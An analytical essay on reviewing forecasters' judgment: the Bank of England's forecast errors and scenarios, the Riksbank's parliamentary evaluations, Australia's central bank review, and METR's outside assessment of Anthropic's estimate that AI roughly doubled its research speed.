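Until 2025 the published forecast was supposed to be the MPC's "best collective judgement". Staff now propose a forecast, and the Bank publishes it if a majority of the nine members agree that it is a reasonable baseline. The change came with the November 2025 forecast, which the broker Pepperstone discussed in its *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025). This agreement covers inflation, growth, unemployment and spare capacity. Staff alone produce the figures for other variables, including wages.

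The new wording represents disagreement more honestly, since a member who expects something else no longer has to put their name to the forecast. But "reasonable" is a much looser standard than "best". Suppose the nine members' own forecasts of inflation in two years are 1.6%, 1.7% and so on up to 2.4%, and each accepts any figure within 0.3 points of their own. At least five members would then accept any baseline from 1.7% to 2.3%, and staff could put the forecast anywhere in that range. The range is 0.6 points wide, as large as the Bank's typical error before the pandemic when forecasting inflation two years ahead.

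The baseline can also come with conditions that make it hard to score. In the Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the baseline showed what the majority thought likely if neither of two risks, stubborn inflation and weak demand, materialised to a meaningful degree. If inflation had then proved stubborn, the forecast would have been wrong, but the Bank could have replied that the forecast assumed this would not happen.

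Taylor welcomes the larger role for staff but says that a clean separation between their work and the members' is some way off.

### Scoring ten years of forecasts

Bernanke had asked Bank of England staff to examine large forecast errors regularly. They published their first full response, the *Forecast Evaluation Report*, in January 2026 and plan to publish more. The report scores the central forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment from 43 quarterly rounds between February 2015 and August 2025. It does not score the fan charts, which show the probabilities the Bank attached to different outcomes.

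To judge whether anyone could have done better at the time, staff built benchmark forecasts from the information then available. For each round they took the data as they stood that quarter, re-estimated each model on them, ran it forward and compared the result with what happened. They used three models:

- a rule that predicts each variable from its own past values
- a statistical model that tracks how 20 variables move together
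- COMPASS without the adjustments that staff and MPC members usually add

They also used the average of outside forecasters, which the Bank had recorded at the time. Abiry and colleagues turned the tests into a Python package, and the Bank put the code and data online, so an outsider who thinks the Bank chose an easy benchmark can try a harder one.

The typical miss (RMSE) grew sharply after the pandemic for everything except unemployment. The figures are in percentage points.

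| | One year ahead, 2015–19 | One year ahead, 2022–25 | Two years ahead, 2015–19 | Two years ahead, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Unemployment | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The next table shows each benchmark's RMSE for the whole decade divided by the Bank's. A figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

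| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: own past values | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: 20-variable model | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS alone | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation: outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth: own past values | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: own past values | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment: outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

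As the Bank emphasises, no benchmark beat its forecasts overall, but their advantage on inflation disappears after the first year. Two years ahead, when a change in interest rates has its full effect, the Bank's forecasts were no more accurate than a rule based only on past inflation, and slightly less accurate than COMPASS alone. Staff describe the two-year results as broadly similar. The comparison also favours COMPASS, because staff used the version they finished in 2025, which they had redesigned after seeing what energy prices did in 2022. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that human judgment improved the inflation forecasts beyond the first year.

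Matching the benchmarks also does not show that the errors were unavoidable. Staff estimated the two statistical models on data from 1997 onwards and COMPASS on data from 1987, so none of the estimates used the inflation of the 1970s, which Hendry and Muellbauer had wanted the Bank to use as a test. Models estimated on decades of low inflation were likely to all miss a surge.

The Bank's labour market forecasts were its weakest. For unemployment in the current quarter, the simple rule's typical error was about a third of the Bank's. Much of that gap comes from the pandemic, when the Bank kept assuming that the furlough scheme would end on the announced date. But the Bank's unemployment forecasts were also too high on average across the decade, by 0.4 percentage points for forecasts one year ahead, and its evaluation office had reported the same tendency in 2015.

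The bias in the other forecasts is harder to learn from. Two years ahead, wage forecasts were 0.8 points too high on average in 2015–19 and 3.1 points too low in 2022–25. Inflation forecasts had almost no bias in the first period and were 3.9 points too low in the second. The simple rule for inflation was too low by the same amount in the second period, which suggests that the bias came largely from the shocks of those years. Forecasters who had lowered their wage forecasts to correct for the 2015–19 bias would have made the 2022–25 errors larger.

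Staff also ran eight tests of weak efficiency, which show whether the Bank's own past forecasts could have improved later ones. The inflation forecasts failed one test, at three years ahead, while the unemployment forecasts failed seven. The growth and wage forecasts each failed several.

All these results rest on less evidence than 43 independent rounds would provide. Only the 31 rounds up to August 2022 were old enough for staff to check their three-year-ahead forecasts. Three-year forecasts made a quarter apart also share eleven of their twelve quarters, so a single shock affects the errors of many successive forecasts. The whole period contains only three or four three-year windows that don't overlap, and one of them includes the inflation surge. For forecasts made since August 2021, staff had only five three-year errors.

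### What the 2022 miss was made of

In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall back toward 2%. Instead, inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. It averaged 10.8% in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the August 2021 forecast of 2.6%.

Staff put the actual energy prices into COMPASS and ran the forecast again. Energy prices, including their effects on businesses' costs and on spending, accounted for about 4 points, or half of the error. The Bank considers the rise in energy prices the most important cause of the miss. It had taken its gas prices from the market, and by the summer of 2022 the prices it had assumed were 77% below the actual price.

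Staff attribute most of the rest to global export prices, the prices that Britain's trading partners charge for their goods and services. These rose faster than expected because supply chains were strained and people were buying more goods. Under the Bank's usual assumptions about how import costs affect British shop prices, this unexpected rise explains almost 1 point. Staff estimate that export prices added a further 2 points because companies passed on their costs faster and more fully than usual. These figures come from different calculations, so their total of 7 points is approximate.

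The Bank groups both effects of export prices under "global factors", but only the smaller one was a shock from abroad. The other 2 points arose because the Bank had misunderstood how British prices would respond. Staff arrived at the figure by studying which consumer prices had risen, so they did not have to show that a model available in 2021 could have produced it.

Taylor objects to treating such errors as failures, since neither the Bank nor the markets knew what energy would cost. He compares it to marking students on "this week's homework using last week's answer key". That is fair about energy prices, though the war in Ukraine was not the only reason they rose. By the Bank's figures, gas prices had risen by more than 600% in the year to January 2022, the month before Russia invaded, so anyone forecasting after that already knew much of the bad news.

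His defence is weaker for the period after the peak. Forecasts made since August 2021 underpredicted inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth by nearly 3. Energy prices cannot explain this. After the forecasts of November 2021 to August 2022, energy prices fell by more than the Bank had assumed, which should have left inflation below those forecasts.

Bank staff think the main reason was second-round effects, in which workers ask for higher pay because prices have risen and companies raise prices again to cover the higher wages. Using a model by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard adapted to Britain, they estimate that these effects were adding almost a percentage point to inflation in late 2023. MPC members had already been adjusting the forecasts upward for this, and the errors would have been larger if they hadn't. Workers and companies may also have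 changed their behaviour permanently, but staff cannot yet tell.

Two Bank researchers, Kanngiesser and Willems, found a related problem when they applied Blanchard and Leigh's method for studying budget cuts to the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024. The Bank seemed to have underestimated how much higher wages raise prices two to three years later and how much low unemployment adds to inflation. It also seemed to have underestimated the effect of interest rates, which would have made its inflation forecasts too high and partly offset the other two errors. The results depend on the period and on which unusual observations the researchers leave out, so staff treat them as leads for further work.

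Shocks therefore explain about half of the peak error but almost none of the later errors. The later errors matter more for judging the Bank, because raising interest rates in early 2022 could have done little about inflation that autumn but could have affected inflation in 2024. The Bank warns that its findings do not imply that policymakers set rates wrongly given what they knew. The findings do show that the MPC was working with two-year forecasts that understated how long high inflation would last.

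### Errors in the other direction

By the time the Bank published these findings, its forecast errors had changed direction. Taylor describes a run of forecasts from February 2025 to February 2026 that tended to overpredict inflation and wages and underpredict unemployment. He attributes this partly to the market path for interest rates, which led staff to assume that spending would rebound, when households in fact kept saving.

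Taylor thinks the Bank made the problem worse by building each forecast on the last, because old distortions stayed in as staff added new data. He would replace the market path with one that staff produce from a model, as Sweden's central bank does. The episode covers only five overlapping forecasts, and Taylor acknowledges that later revisions to the data, especially on saving, also contributed. Still, it shows the danger of correcting forecasts for past bias, since raising the 2025 inflation forecasts because those of 2021–23 were too low would have made them less accurate.

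### April 2026: three scenarios and no central forecast

In February 2026 the Bank expected inflation to return to 2% in April and stay close to it. War in the Middle East then disrupted energy supplies, and oil rose from about $64 a barrel before the February forecast to about $100 before the April one. In the Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the MPC set out three scenarios and called none of them central. It had last gone without a central forecast in May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

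| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | Follow market futures | Same peak, slower fall | Much higher for a long time |
| Oil, peak and end of period | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

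All three scenarios assume the same market path for interest rates. Staff also calculated how the rate might respond in each one under several simple rules. In Scenario C, most of the rules gave rates well above the market path.

The Bank cited the difficulty of forecasting inflation during large cost shocks and Bernanke's advice to consider scenarios. But the April report went further than Bernanke, who had recommended using scenarios alongside a central forecast that was given less weight.

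The scenarios gave MPC members a way to explain what would change their minds. In May, Swati Dhingra said that policy looked tight enough to avoid a rate rise if Scenario B came about, according to investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026). Sarah Breeden said the Bank would have to move quickly, and possibly forcefully, if the conflict dragged on and second-round effects were pronounced. A Bank survey also asked investors what interest rates they expected in each scenario. Taylor found their answers in line with his sketch of how the MPC would react, which suggests investors had understood the message.

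He nevertheless thinks that scenarios cannot replace a central forecast. His basic argument is about how staff build them. A forecast depends on the inputs D, such as energy prices, and on the model M that turns them into inflation and growth:

forecast = f(D, M)

Staff make a scenario by changing D, M or both from some starting point. If the starting point is wrong, every scenario built on it will be wrong too. So the Bank still has a central forecast even when it leaves it out, and still has to get it right.

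This is a good argument for keeping a central forecast inside the Bank, but it doesn't show that the Bank has to publish it. Taylor's argument for publishing relies on how people use forecasts. Households, companies and investors need some idea of the most likely path to make sense of news, and if the Bank doesn't offer one, somebody else will. People may also assume that the middle of three scenarios is the most likely, whether or not the Bank thinks so.

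Taylor also points out that in the three scenarios, higher energy prices always came with stronger second-round effects, so readers could not separate the two. He arranged the possibilities in a grid and added Scenario T, which follows the Bank's traditional method, and Scenario M, taken from a speech by his colleague Megan Greene.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Usual second-round effects | Strong second-round effects |
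|---|---|---|---|
| Market futures | A | T | |
| Slower fall | | B | M |
| Much higher | | | C |

Scenario T lay between A and B. Taylor regarded A, B and T as fairly central on the information available in April, while staff had set the energy prices in Scenario C at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. A reader who gave the three published scenarios equal weight would have greatly overestimated the risk of Scenario C, the worst of them. Taylor suggests attaching rough probabilities to future scenarios, and keeping a library of scenarios ready for use, as the European Central Bank does.

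The case for leaving out a central forecast is that it would have looked much more certain than it was. Energy prices depended on how long a war would last, which economists have no special ability to predict, and the February forecast had become obsolete within weeks. Taylor acknowledges that this uncertainty was a key reason for the decision and that most reactions were favourable. A central forecast would also have relied on the market interest-rate path that he considers misleading.

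Events since then partly support both arguments. At first the outlook improved, and by June staff expected inflation to peak at about 3¼%. Energy prices then rose again, and by November the Bank expected inflation of around 5% in mid-2027. Scenarios A and B had put it at 2.9% and 3.2%, so a central forecast based on Scenario T would have been about 2 points below the November outlook. Scenario C, at 5.6%, gave readers a better warning.

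But the Bank said in November that it had seen little sign of second-round effects. A large rise in energy prices with weak second-round effects belongs in the bottom left of Taylor's grid, which none of the April scenarios covered. That placement may change, since Taylor noted that second-round effects would hardly show in the first year and that a big enough energy shock might make them inevitable.

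The Bank is also harder to hold to account when it publishes no central forecast. The MPC gave no probabilities for its three April scenarios and didn't say which was most likely, so nobody can say that its forecast was too high or too low.

### The central forecast returns

The Bank went without a central forecast for one quarter. The July issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has a central projection that the MPC judged a reasonable baseline, together with a milder and an adverse scenario. The MPC said that the risks to inflation were on the upside and that the three projections did not cover every possible outcome. Three of the MPC's nine members voted to raise rates at that month's meeting.

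The November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again presents two scenarios alongside a central projection. This arrangement is close to what Bernanke recommended, and to Taylor's view that scenarios should supplement a central forecast.

Outsiders still concentrate on the single forecast figure. The Resolution Foundation, a British research group on living standards, responded to the November forecast with *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*, which also estimated a £670 cost to the average private-sector salary the next year. Taylor seems to have been right that people want a baseline. Their attention to it also means that publishing scenarios does not by itself get them to think about a range of outcomes.

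### Looking for changes nobody has noticed

Staff can only write scenarios about dangers that someone has already thought of. In June 2025 the Bank's evaluation office reported on horizon scanning, the search for fundamental changes that could alter the Bank's work, often looking further ahead than its three-year forecasts. Parts of the Bank were already doing this, but the evaluators wanted them to coordinate better. They made nine recommendations, including a common definition, closer contact with outside experts, and more time for the Bank's committees to discuss the results.

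The Bank accepted all nine recommendations, according to its *IEO horizon scanning evaluation* (2025). It appointed a senior sponsor and planned a working group to train staff, keep a shared library and develop long-term scenarios, with reviews of the group in early and late 2026. Outside experts would help suggest ideas and challenge nearly finished work. The Bank also said that horizon scanning discussions needed a different format from ordinary committee meetings.

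Most of these steps are easy to verify, but they give little evidence of whether the Bank will notice the next large change in time. A trial project, due by early 2026, was to look at combining the trends followed by two other committees, one that supervises banks and one that watches for risks to the whole financial system. The trial did not include the MPC, so it could not show whether horizon scanning would affect interest-rate decisions.

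## Outside reviews of the Swedish and Australian central banks

Politicians commissioned the reviews in Sweden and Australia, whereas the Bank of England chose Bernanke to review its forecasts and set his terms, and the Fed reviewed its framework itself. Sweden's parliament commissions a review every few years, whatever the state of the economy. Australia's government ordered one in July 2022, two months after the country's central bank raised interest rates, which it had not expected to do until 2024.

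### Sweden's regular evaluations

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, operates under a mandate from the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. The parliament's Committee on Finance has commissioned five long-term evaluations of the bank, each by two outside economists (Riksdag, *The Committee on Finance's monetary policy evaluations*).

| Years covered | Evaluators | A main point |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2005 | Francesco Giavazzi and Frederic Mishkin | The Riksbank should base its forecasts on its own expected interest rate |
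| 2005–2010 | Charles Goodhart and Jean-Charles Rochet | The law left responsibility for financial stability unclear |
| 2010–2015 | Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King | The Riksbank was slow to cut rates, and markets did not believe its rate forecasts |
| 2015–2020 | Karnit Flug and Patrick Honohan | Policy was well judged |
| 2015–2024 | Morten Ravn and Carolyn Wilkins | The Riksbank analysed the risks of its bond purchases too little |

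The committee sends each report to public bodies and universities for comment and then reports to the full parliament. According to an internal Riksbank memo (2022), the bank's Executive Board, which sets interest rates, always has to reply because the evaluation is part of the committee's scrutiny.

The third evaluation is the most instructive, because it dealt with a board whose members had fallen out in public. For *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015*, Goodfriend and King (2015) interviewed everyone who had served on the board in those years and followed the argument through the published minutes of its meetings. To guard against hindsight, they put every chart and table at the back, so that readers would read about each decision without seeing what happened next. King had been governor of the Bank of England until 2013, and the evaluators' secretary was on loan from the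 Riksbank, so the review was less independent than its commissioning suggests.

### Interest-rate forecasts that were too high

Since February 2007 the Riksbank has published a forecast of its own interest rate, the repo rate, for about three years ahead. Giavazzi and Mishkin had encouraged it to do so in their evaluation. Several critics of the Bernanke review wanted the Bank of England to do the same.

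Sweden recovered quickly from the financial crisis, and the board raised the repo rate from 0.25% in June 2010 to 2% in July 2011. Members voted on the forecast path as well as the current rate. The two dissenters in the summer of 2010 were Karolina Ekholm and Lars Svensson, who had proposed judging rate decisions by the forecasts available at the time. The table shows where each expected the rate to be three years later.

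| | July 2010 | September 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Ekholm | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Svensson | 3.8% | 1.75% |
| Actual rate three years later | 1% | 1% |

The majority's forecast error was therefore −2.8 percentage points. Market prices in July implied a rate of 2.25%, which was also too high, but by less than half as much. The Riksbank began cutting the rate in December 2011, lowering it to zero in October 2014 and −0.35% in July 2015. Excluding the effect of mortgage rates, inflation fell from close to the 2% target in 2010 to about 0.5% in 2014.

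Goodfriend and King traced part of the problem to the Riksbank's assumption that interest rates abroad would rise well above the path that markets expected. Higher rates abroad would draw money out of Sweden and weaken its currency, the krona. A weaker krona would make imports more expensive and push up the inflation forecast, which seemed to justify a high Swedish interest rate. The dissenters pointed this out at several meetings, with little effect on how the Riksbank made its forecasts.

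By 2012 the majority were worried about house prices and household debt, so they kept the interest rate higher than the inflation target alone would justify. The evaluators had some sympathy, since the government had not yet decided who should deal with such risks. But the majority never set out a clear framework for this policy or showed evidence that it did more good than harm. The evaluators suspected that the majority had accepted an inflation forecast they did not much believe because it supported the rate they wanted.

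### The verdict and the dissenter's reply

Goodfriend and King judged the rate rises of 2010–2011 "not unreasonable" given the information available, but thought the majority was slow to cut rates later, especially in 2013. They thought the gap between the Riksbank's published rate path and market expectations was by far the most serious problem, and that it weakened the dissenters' case as well as the majority's. The dissenters Svensson and Ekholm had used simulations in which the high published path held back the economy. But if markets expect a rate of 2.25% in three years and the Riksbank forecasts 3.8%, lenders will price long-term loans closer to 2.25%, so a simulation that assumes 3.8% will overstate the harm.

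The evaluators also thought the path had let members avoid the harder argument about the current rate. In September 2010 Svensson wanted a current rate only a quarter of a point below the majority's, but a rate three years ahead that was about two points below theirs. The evaluators called the precision of such views "surreal", given how little anyone could know about the economy that far ahead.

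In *Response to Goodfriend and King's review of Riksbank monetary policy 2010-2015*, Svensson agreed with Goodfriend and King about the years after 2011 and went further, accusing the board majority of deliberately using over-optimistic inflation forecasts. He rejected their verdict on 2010–2011, arguing that the economy was growing fast but from a very low level. Unemployment had reached about 9%, and the Riksbank's own forecasts showed inflation below target and unemployment above a sustainable rate. On those forecasts, he argued, a lower interest rate would have brought both closer to those levels.

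This objection is strong because a rate rise takes a long time to work. The evaluators pointed to inflation being near its target in 2010, but the inflation forecast mattered more than the current figure.

The evaluators had inferred from the small size of Svensson's and Ekholm's dissents that the two broadly accepted the rate rises. Svensson denied this too. He said their rule was to vote at each meeting to lower the rate and the path by one step while forecast inflation was too low and forecast unemployment too high, so a quarter-point dissent was only the first step. The evaluators' figures support him for September 2010, when his path ended at less than half the level of the majority's, but less so for July, when he accepted the majority's endpoint of 3.8% and only wanted to get there more gradually.

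Two Riksbank economists disputed another of the evaluators' findings, that the board had relied too heavily on models. Lindé and Reslow (2016), in *En myt att Riksbankens prognoser styrts av modeller* ("A myth that models have governed the Riksbank's forecasts"), found that models had very little influence on the forecasts published since 2006, and that revisions to them came from new judgments. The evaluators could have formed their impression from the minutes, which often discuss models. If Lindé and Reslow are right, better models would have done little to correct the forecasts, and Svensson's accusation becomes more plausible.

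### What the Riksbank changed

When the Riksbank announced its reply, it noted that the report's comments were mainly positive. It welcomed a coming review of the central bank law, agreed that the law should state the bank's responsibility for financial stability more clearly, and saw advantages in using a different measure of inflation for the target. The bank did not mention the interest-rate path in the announcement.

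Parliament's evaluators had recommended that the Riksbank study its experience with the repo-rate path, and in 2017 the bank reviewed its own forecasts. It acknowledged that neither its rate forecasts nor other people's had been very accurate, and that its own had at times differed greatly from market rates. It still concluded, in *Good experiences of the repo-rate path*, that the path had helped its analysis and communication. In a separate comparison covering ten years, the Riksbank found that its repo-rate forecasts were among the least accurate of any forecaster's.

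The next large error was in the opposite direction. From April 2020 to November 2021, the Riksbank forecast that its rate would stay at zero for about three years, according to a comparison of central banks in *An RBA fit for the future* (2023), the report of the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia. In February 2022 it forecast no rise until the second half of 2024, but it raised the rate in April 2022.

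The fourth evaluation came out at almost the same time but could not cover any of this. The Committee on Finance had decided on it in June 2020 (Riksbank, 2022), and *Evaluation of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2015-2020* (Flug and Honohan, 2022) stopped at the end of 2020. Its conclusion was much more favourable than those of the earlier evaluations. The Riksbank (2022) summarised it as finding that policy had been "well-judged" and in line with good international practice, and agreed with most of the recommendations. It defended completing its pandemic bond purchases, arguing that stopping early would have damaged its credibility while the pandemic was still going on. There is little sign that this evaluation changed much, perhaps because it found few problems.

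The committee itself made a more useful change in 2023, when it also began commissioning a yearly evaluation by researchers at Stockholm University, which is close to what Svensson had asked for in his reply. According to Stockholm University's *Report on the Swedish national bank (Riksbanken)*, the first evaluation concluded that the Riksbank should have raised its rate in February 2022 and that its inflation forecasts were substandard even allowing for the great uncertainty. That judgment came about 15 months after the February decision, whereas Goodfriend and King's verdict on the summer of 2010 had taken more than five years.

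Ravn and Wilkins published the fifth long-term evaluation in January 2026. The Riksdag's *Evaluation of the Riksbank’s monetary policy 2015–2024* reports that they found shortcomings, "with the benefit of hindsight", in the size and make-up of the bond purchases and in the analysis of risk. They reviewed the same six years that Flug and Honohan had approved of, but also four more in which inflation surged.

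The main benefit of having parliament commission the reviews was candour. Goodfriend and King said the board's quarrels damaged the Riksbank's reputation, and blamed the government's "dithering" for leaving nobody clearly in charge of financial stability. Evaluators hired by the Riksbank would have found it awkward to make either criticism. But the reviewers could not make anyone act. Goodhart and Rochet had raised the same gap in financial regulation in the previous evaluation, and the regulator still lacked clear legal powers in 2015.

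The Riksbank also faced a political risk. Robinson's *Legislators seek to clip Riksbank policy freedom* reports that a cross-party parliamentary inquiry later proposed making the inflation target harder to change, reducing the governor's influence over interest rates, and allowing purchases of private bonds only as a last resort. Some of these changes may be sensible, but a parliament that regularly evaluates its central bank also gets regular opportunities to limit the bank's freedom.

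### Australia's guidance about 2024

Sweden's board disagreed openly and still kept a bad forecast. The board of the Reserve Bank of Australia seldom disagreed at all.

In October 2020 the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, Philip Lowe, said in a speech that he did not expect to raise interest rates for at least three years. From February 2021 the bank officially said that the conditions for a rise would not be met "until 2024 at the earliest". The main condition was that inflation should be sustainably within the bank's target range of 2–3%, but many people took the statement as a promise. In November 2021 Lowe still thought the first rise was likely to come in 2024. The bank raised rates in May 2022, and by the end of that year inflation was 7.8%.

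Jim Chalmers, Australia's treasurer (its finance minister), announced the review that July. The Australian Treasury's *Reserve Bank of Australia review* describes it as the first wide-ranging review since the current system began in the 1990s. Chalmers appointed Carolyn Wilkins, a former deputy governor of Canada's central bank who later evaluated the Riksbank; the economist Renée Fry-McKibbin; and the senior public servant Gordon de Brouwer. They held hundreds of interviews, ran focus groups, surveyed staff and read internal papers, and reported in March 2023. They concentrated on how the bank made decisions and did not try to judge the level of interest rates.

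### What the board was not told

The board that set Australia's interest rates had nine members: the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury and six part-time outsiders, few of them experts in monetary policy. Members received their papers on a Friday and met for a little under four hours the following Tuesday. According to the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia, they had not voted against a recommendation from the bank's management in at least a decade. This is not strong evidence that they failed to challenge management, because the board normally decided by broad agreement without recording votes, and managers may have avoided proposing anything that members would reject.

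The panel has much better evidence from the pandemic. In 2019 staff warned the board about the drawbacks of tying interest-rate guidance to dates. A year later Lowe added a date to the guidance in his speech, and the board had received no written briefing proposing the change.

The bank had also promised to hold the yield on three-year government bonds at about 0.25%, later 0.1%, by buying as many bonds as necessary. No comparable central bank introduced such a target in response to the pandemic, and management's preferred option in 2019 had not included one. By mid-2021 some senior staff were telling the governor to drop the target, but nobody passed their views on to the board. When high inflation figures pushed the yield up that October, management stopped defending the target without consulting the board. The board formally abandoned it the following week.

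The board approved a separate programme of bond purchases after reading in its papers that the economic effects would probably be small. The papers included no supporting analysis or estimate of the possible losses. The bank later estimated that the programme had added A$13.5 billion to real GDP and 37,000 jobs over three years, at a likely cost to the bank of A$35–58 billion. These figures are not directly comparable, because a financial loss to the central bank is not the same as lost output, and the purchases also made government borrowing somewhat cheaper. But even rough estimates would have given members something to question. The panel also blamed the members, because it found no sign that they had asked for more.

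Staff described a polite institution where people were careful about disagreeing. About a quarter of current staff said they did not feel safe challenging how things were done, and about half of former staff said they had not felt safe doing so. The figure for current staff is the better guide, because unhappy people are more likely to leave. One submission claimed that senior managers had opposed publishing a paper on the bank's forecast errors because it "reflected poorly on the Bank". Managers took 16 months to respond to another paper, which questioned the level of interest rates.

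More debate among board members might not have produced a better forecast. The bank's predictions of inflation in 2022 were broadly in line with those of the IMF and private economists, and the panel accepted that nobody can know how a different board would have done. But members could have improved the guidance by asking what would happen if inflation rose early, a question that also applied to the Fed's guidance of September 2020. Staff gave the board scenarios in 2021 that varied the course of the pandemic and household spending, but none in which companies' costs rose faster than expected.

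The bank had already reviewed each of its pandemic policies and concluded that they had achieved their aims. The panel compared this to "grading one's own exam". People the panel consulted thought the review of the bond purchases was superficial. They also thought it presented the GDP gains misleadingly, because the bank had not adjusted them for inflation. In its review of the yield target, the bank only briefly mentioned that the target's effect had faded, while researchers at the New York Fed found that the effect became extremely limited.

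### What became law and practice

The panel made 51 recommendations. The Reserve Bank of Australia reported on them in December 2025.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| A separate Monetary Policy Board with more expert outside members | In place since 1 March 2025 |
| Eight longer meetings a year instead of eleven | Done |
| A press conference after every meeting, and publication of votes without names | Done |
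| Direct access to staff for outside members | Members can question staff and ask for extra analysis |
| Publish board papers after five years | The board has promised to publish them after seven |
| A second board, with an outside chair, to oversee management | In place, but the governor chairs it for at least five years |
| End the treasurer's power to overrule the bank | Not adopted |
| An outside group of economists to advise the board | Planned for mid-2026 |
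| A published framework for tools such as bond purchases | Planned for 2026 |

The bank counts 41 of the 51 recommendations as "addressed", including two that the government rejected and one that it changed. The bank's evidence on whether people now speak more freely is weak. It reports that more staff than before said in a survey that colleagues openly discuss differing opinions before decisions, but it gives no figures and accepts that some still do not feel safe to speak up. Publishing the votes should help outsiders judge this, but without names they cannot tell whether the same member keeps dissenting.

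The government's role gave the Australian review a power to bring about change that Sweden's evaluators lacked. Parliament passed the main changes in November 2024, about twenty months after the panel reported. By then the bank had already begun others, such as the press conferences. The panel also had good access to information. It obtained board papers and learned what senior staff had privately told the governor.

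The same arrangement let the government decide on recommendations about its own powers. The panel wanted to end the treasurer's right to overrule the bank because that right weakened the bank's independence, but the government kept it. The new boards also started eight months later than the panel had proposed. Because Chalmers ordered the review while inflation was still rising, the panel had to judge the bank's response before the episode was over. It suggested that a later review look at the response again.

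That may not happen for some time. The bank and the Treasury have agreed to review the monetary policy framework every five years, starting in 2030. They will lead those reviews themselves, as the panel recommended, though the panel also wanted outside experts with a range of views to contribute.

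## How outsiders now check the judgment of AI developers

Politicians in Sweden and Australia could order a review of their central bank without the bank's consent, but AI developers still largely choose who examines their judgment and on what terms. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, carried out one of the most detailed examinations so far. It reviewed claims by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

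Anthropic had to estimate how fast its models were improving, much as a central bank estimates growth in the current quarter, and forecast how fast they would improve next.

### What Anthropic had concluded

In a risk report, an AI developer sets out how its models could cause a catastrophe, what evidence it has and how large it thinks the risk is. Anthropic publishes such reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself that require stronger precautions for more dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the second report, which ran to 186 pages and covered February to July 2026. One of the report's four subjects was automated research. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, models could become more capable faster than anyone can assess them. Anthropic rated this risk "low", though its best tests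 of such work had become too easy for its models.

METR (2026) had already reviewed the same part of the first report, from February, in which Anthropic called the risk very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model concerned, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

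In July Anthropic adopted a threshold that covers this kind of partial automation. Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which its models' capabilities improve, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted version.

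In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

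The difference matters because the threshold is at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Anthropic's private estimate was reasonable given the uncertain evidence. Anthropic's mistake was to publish only which side of the threshold it thought more likely, without saying how close the call was.

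### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR also made its own assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

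The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast the index had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

An outside reader redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found a recent trend of about 29 points a year. The ratio of the recent trend to the earlier one was 1.9, so the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year. Other reasonable choices give quite different results.

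| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
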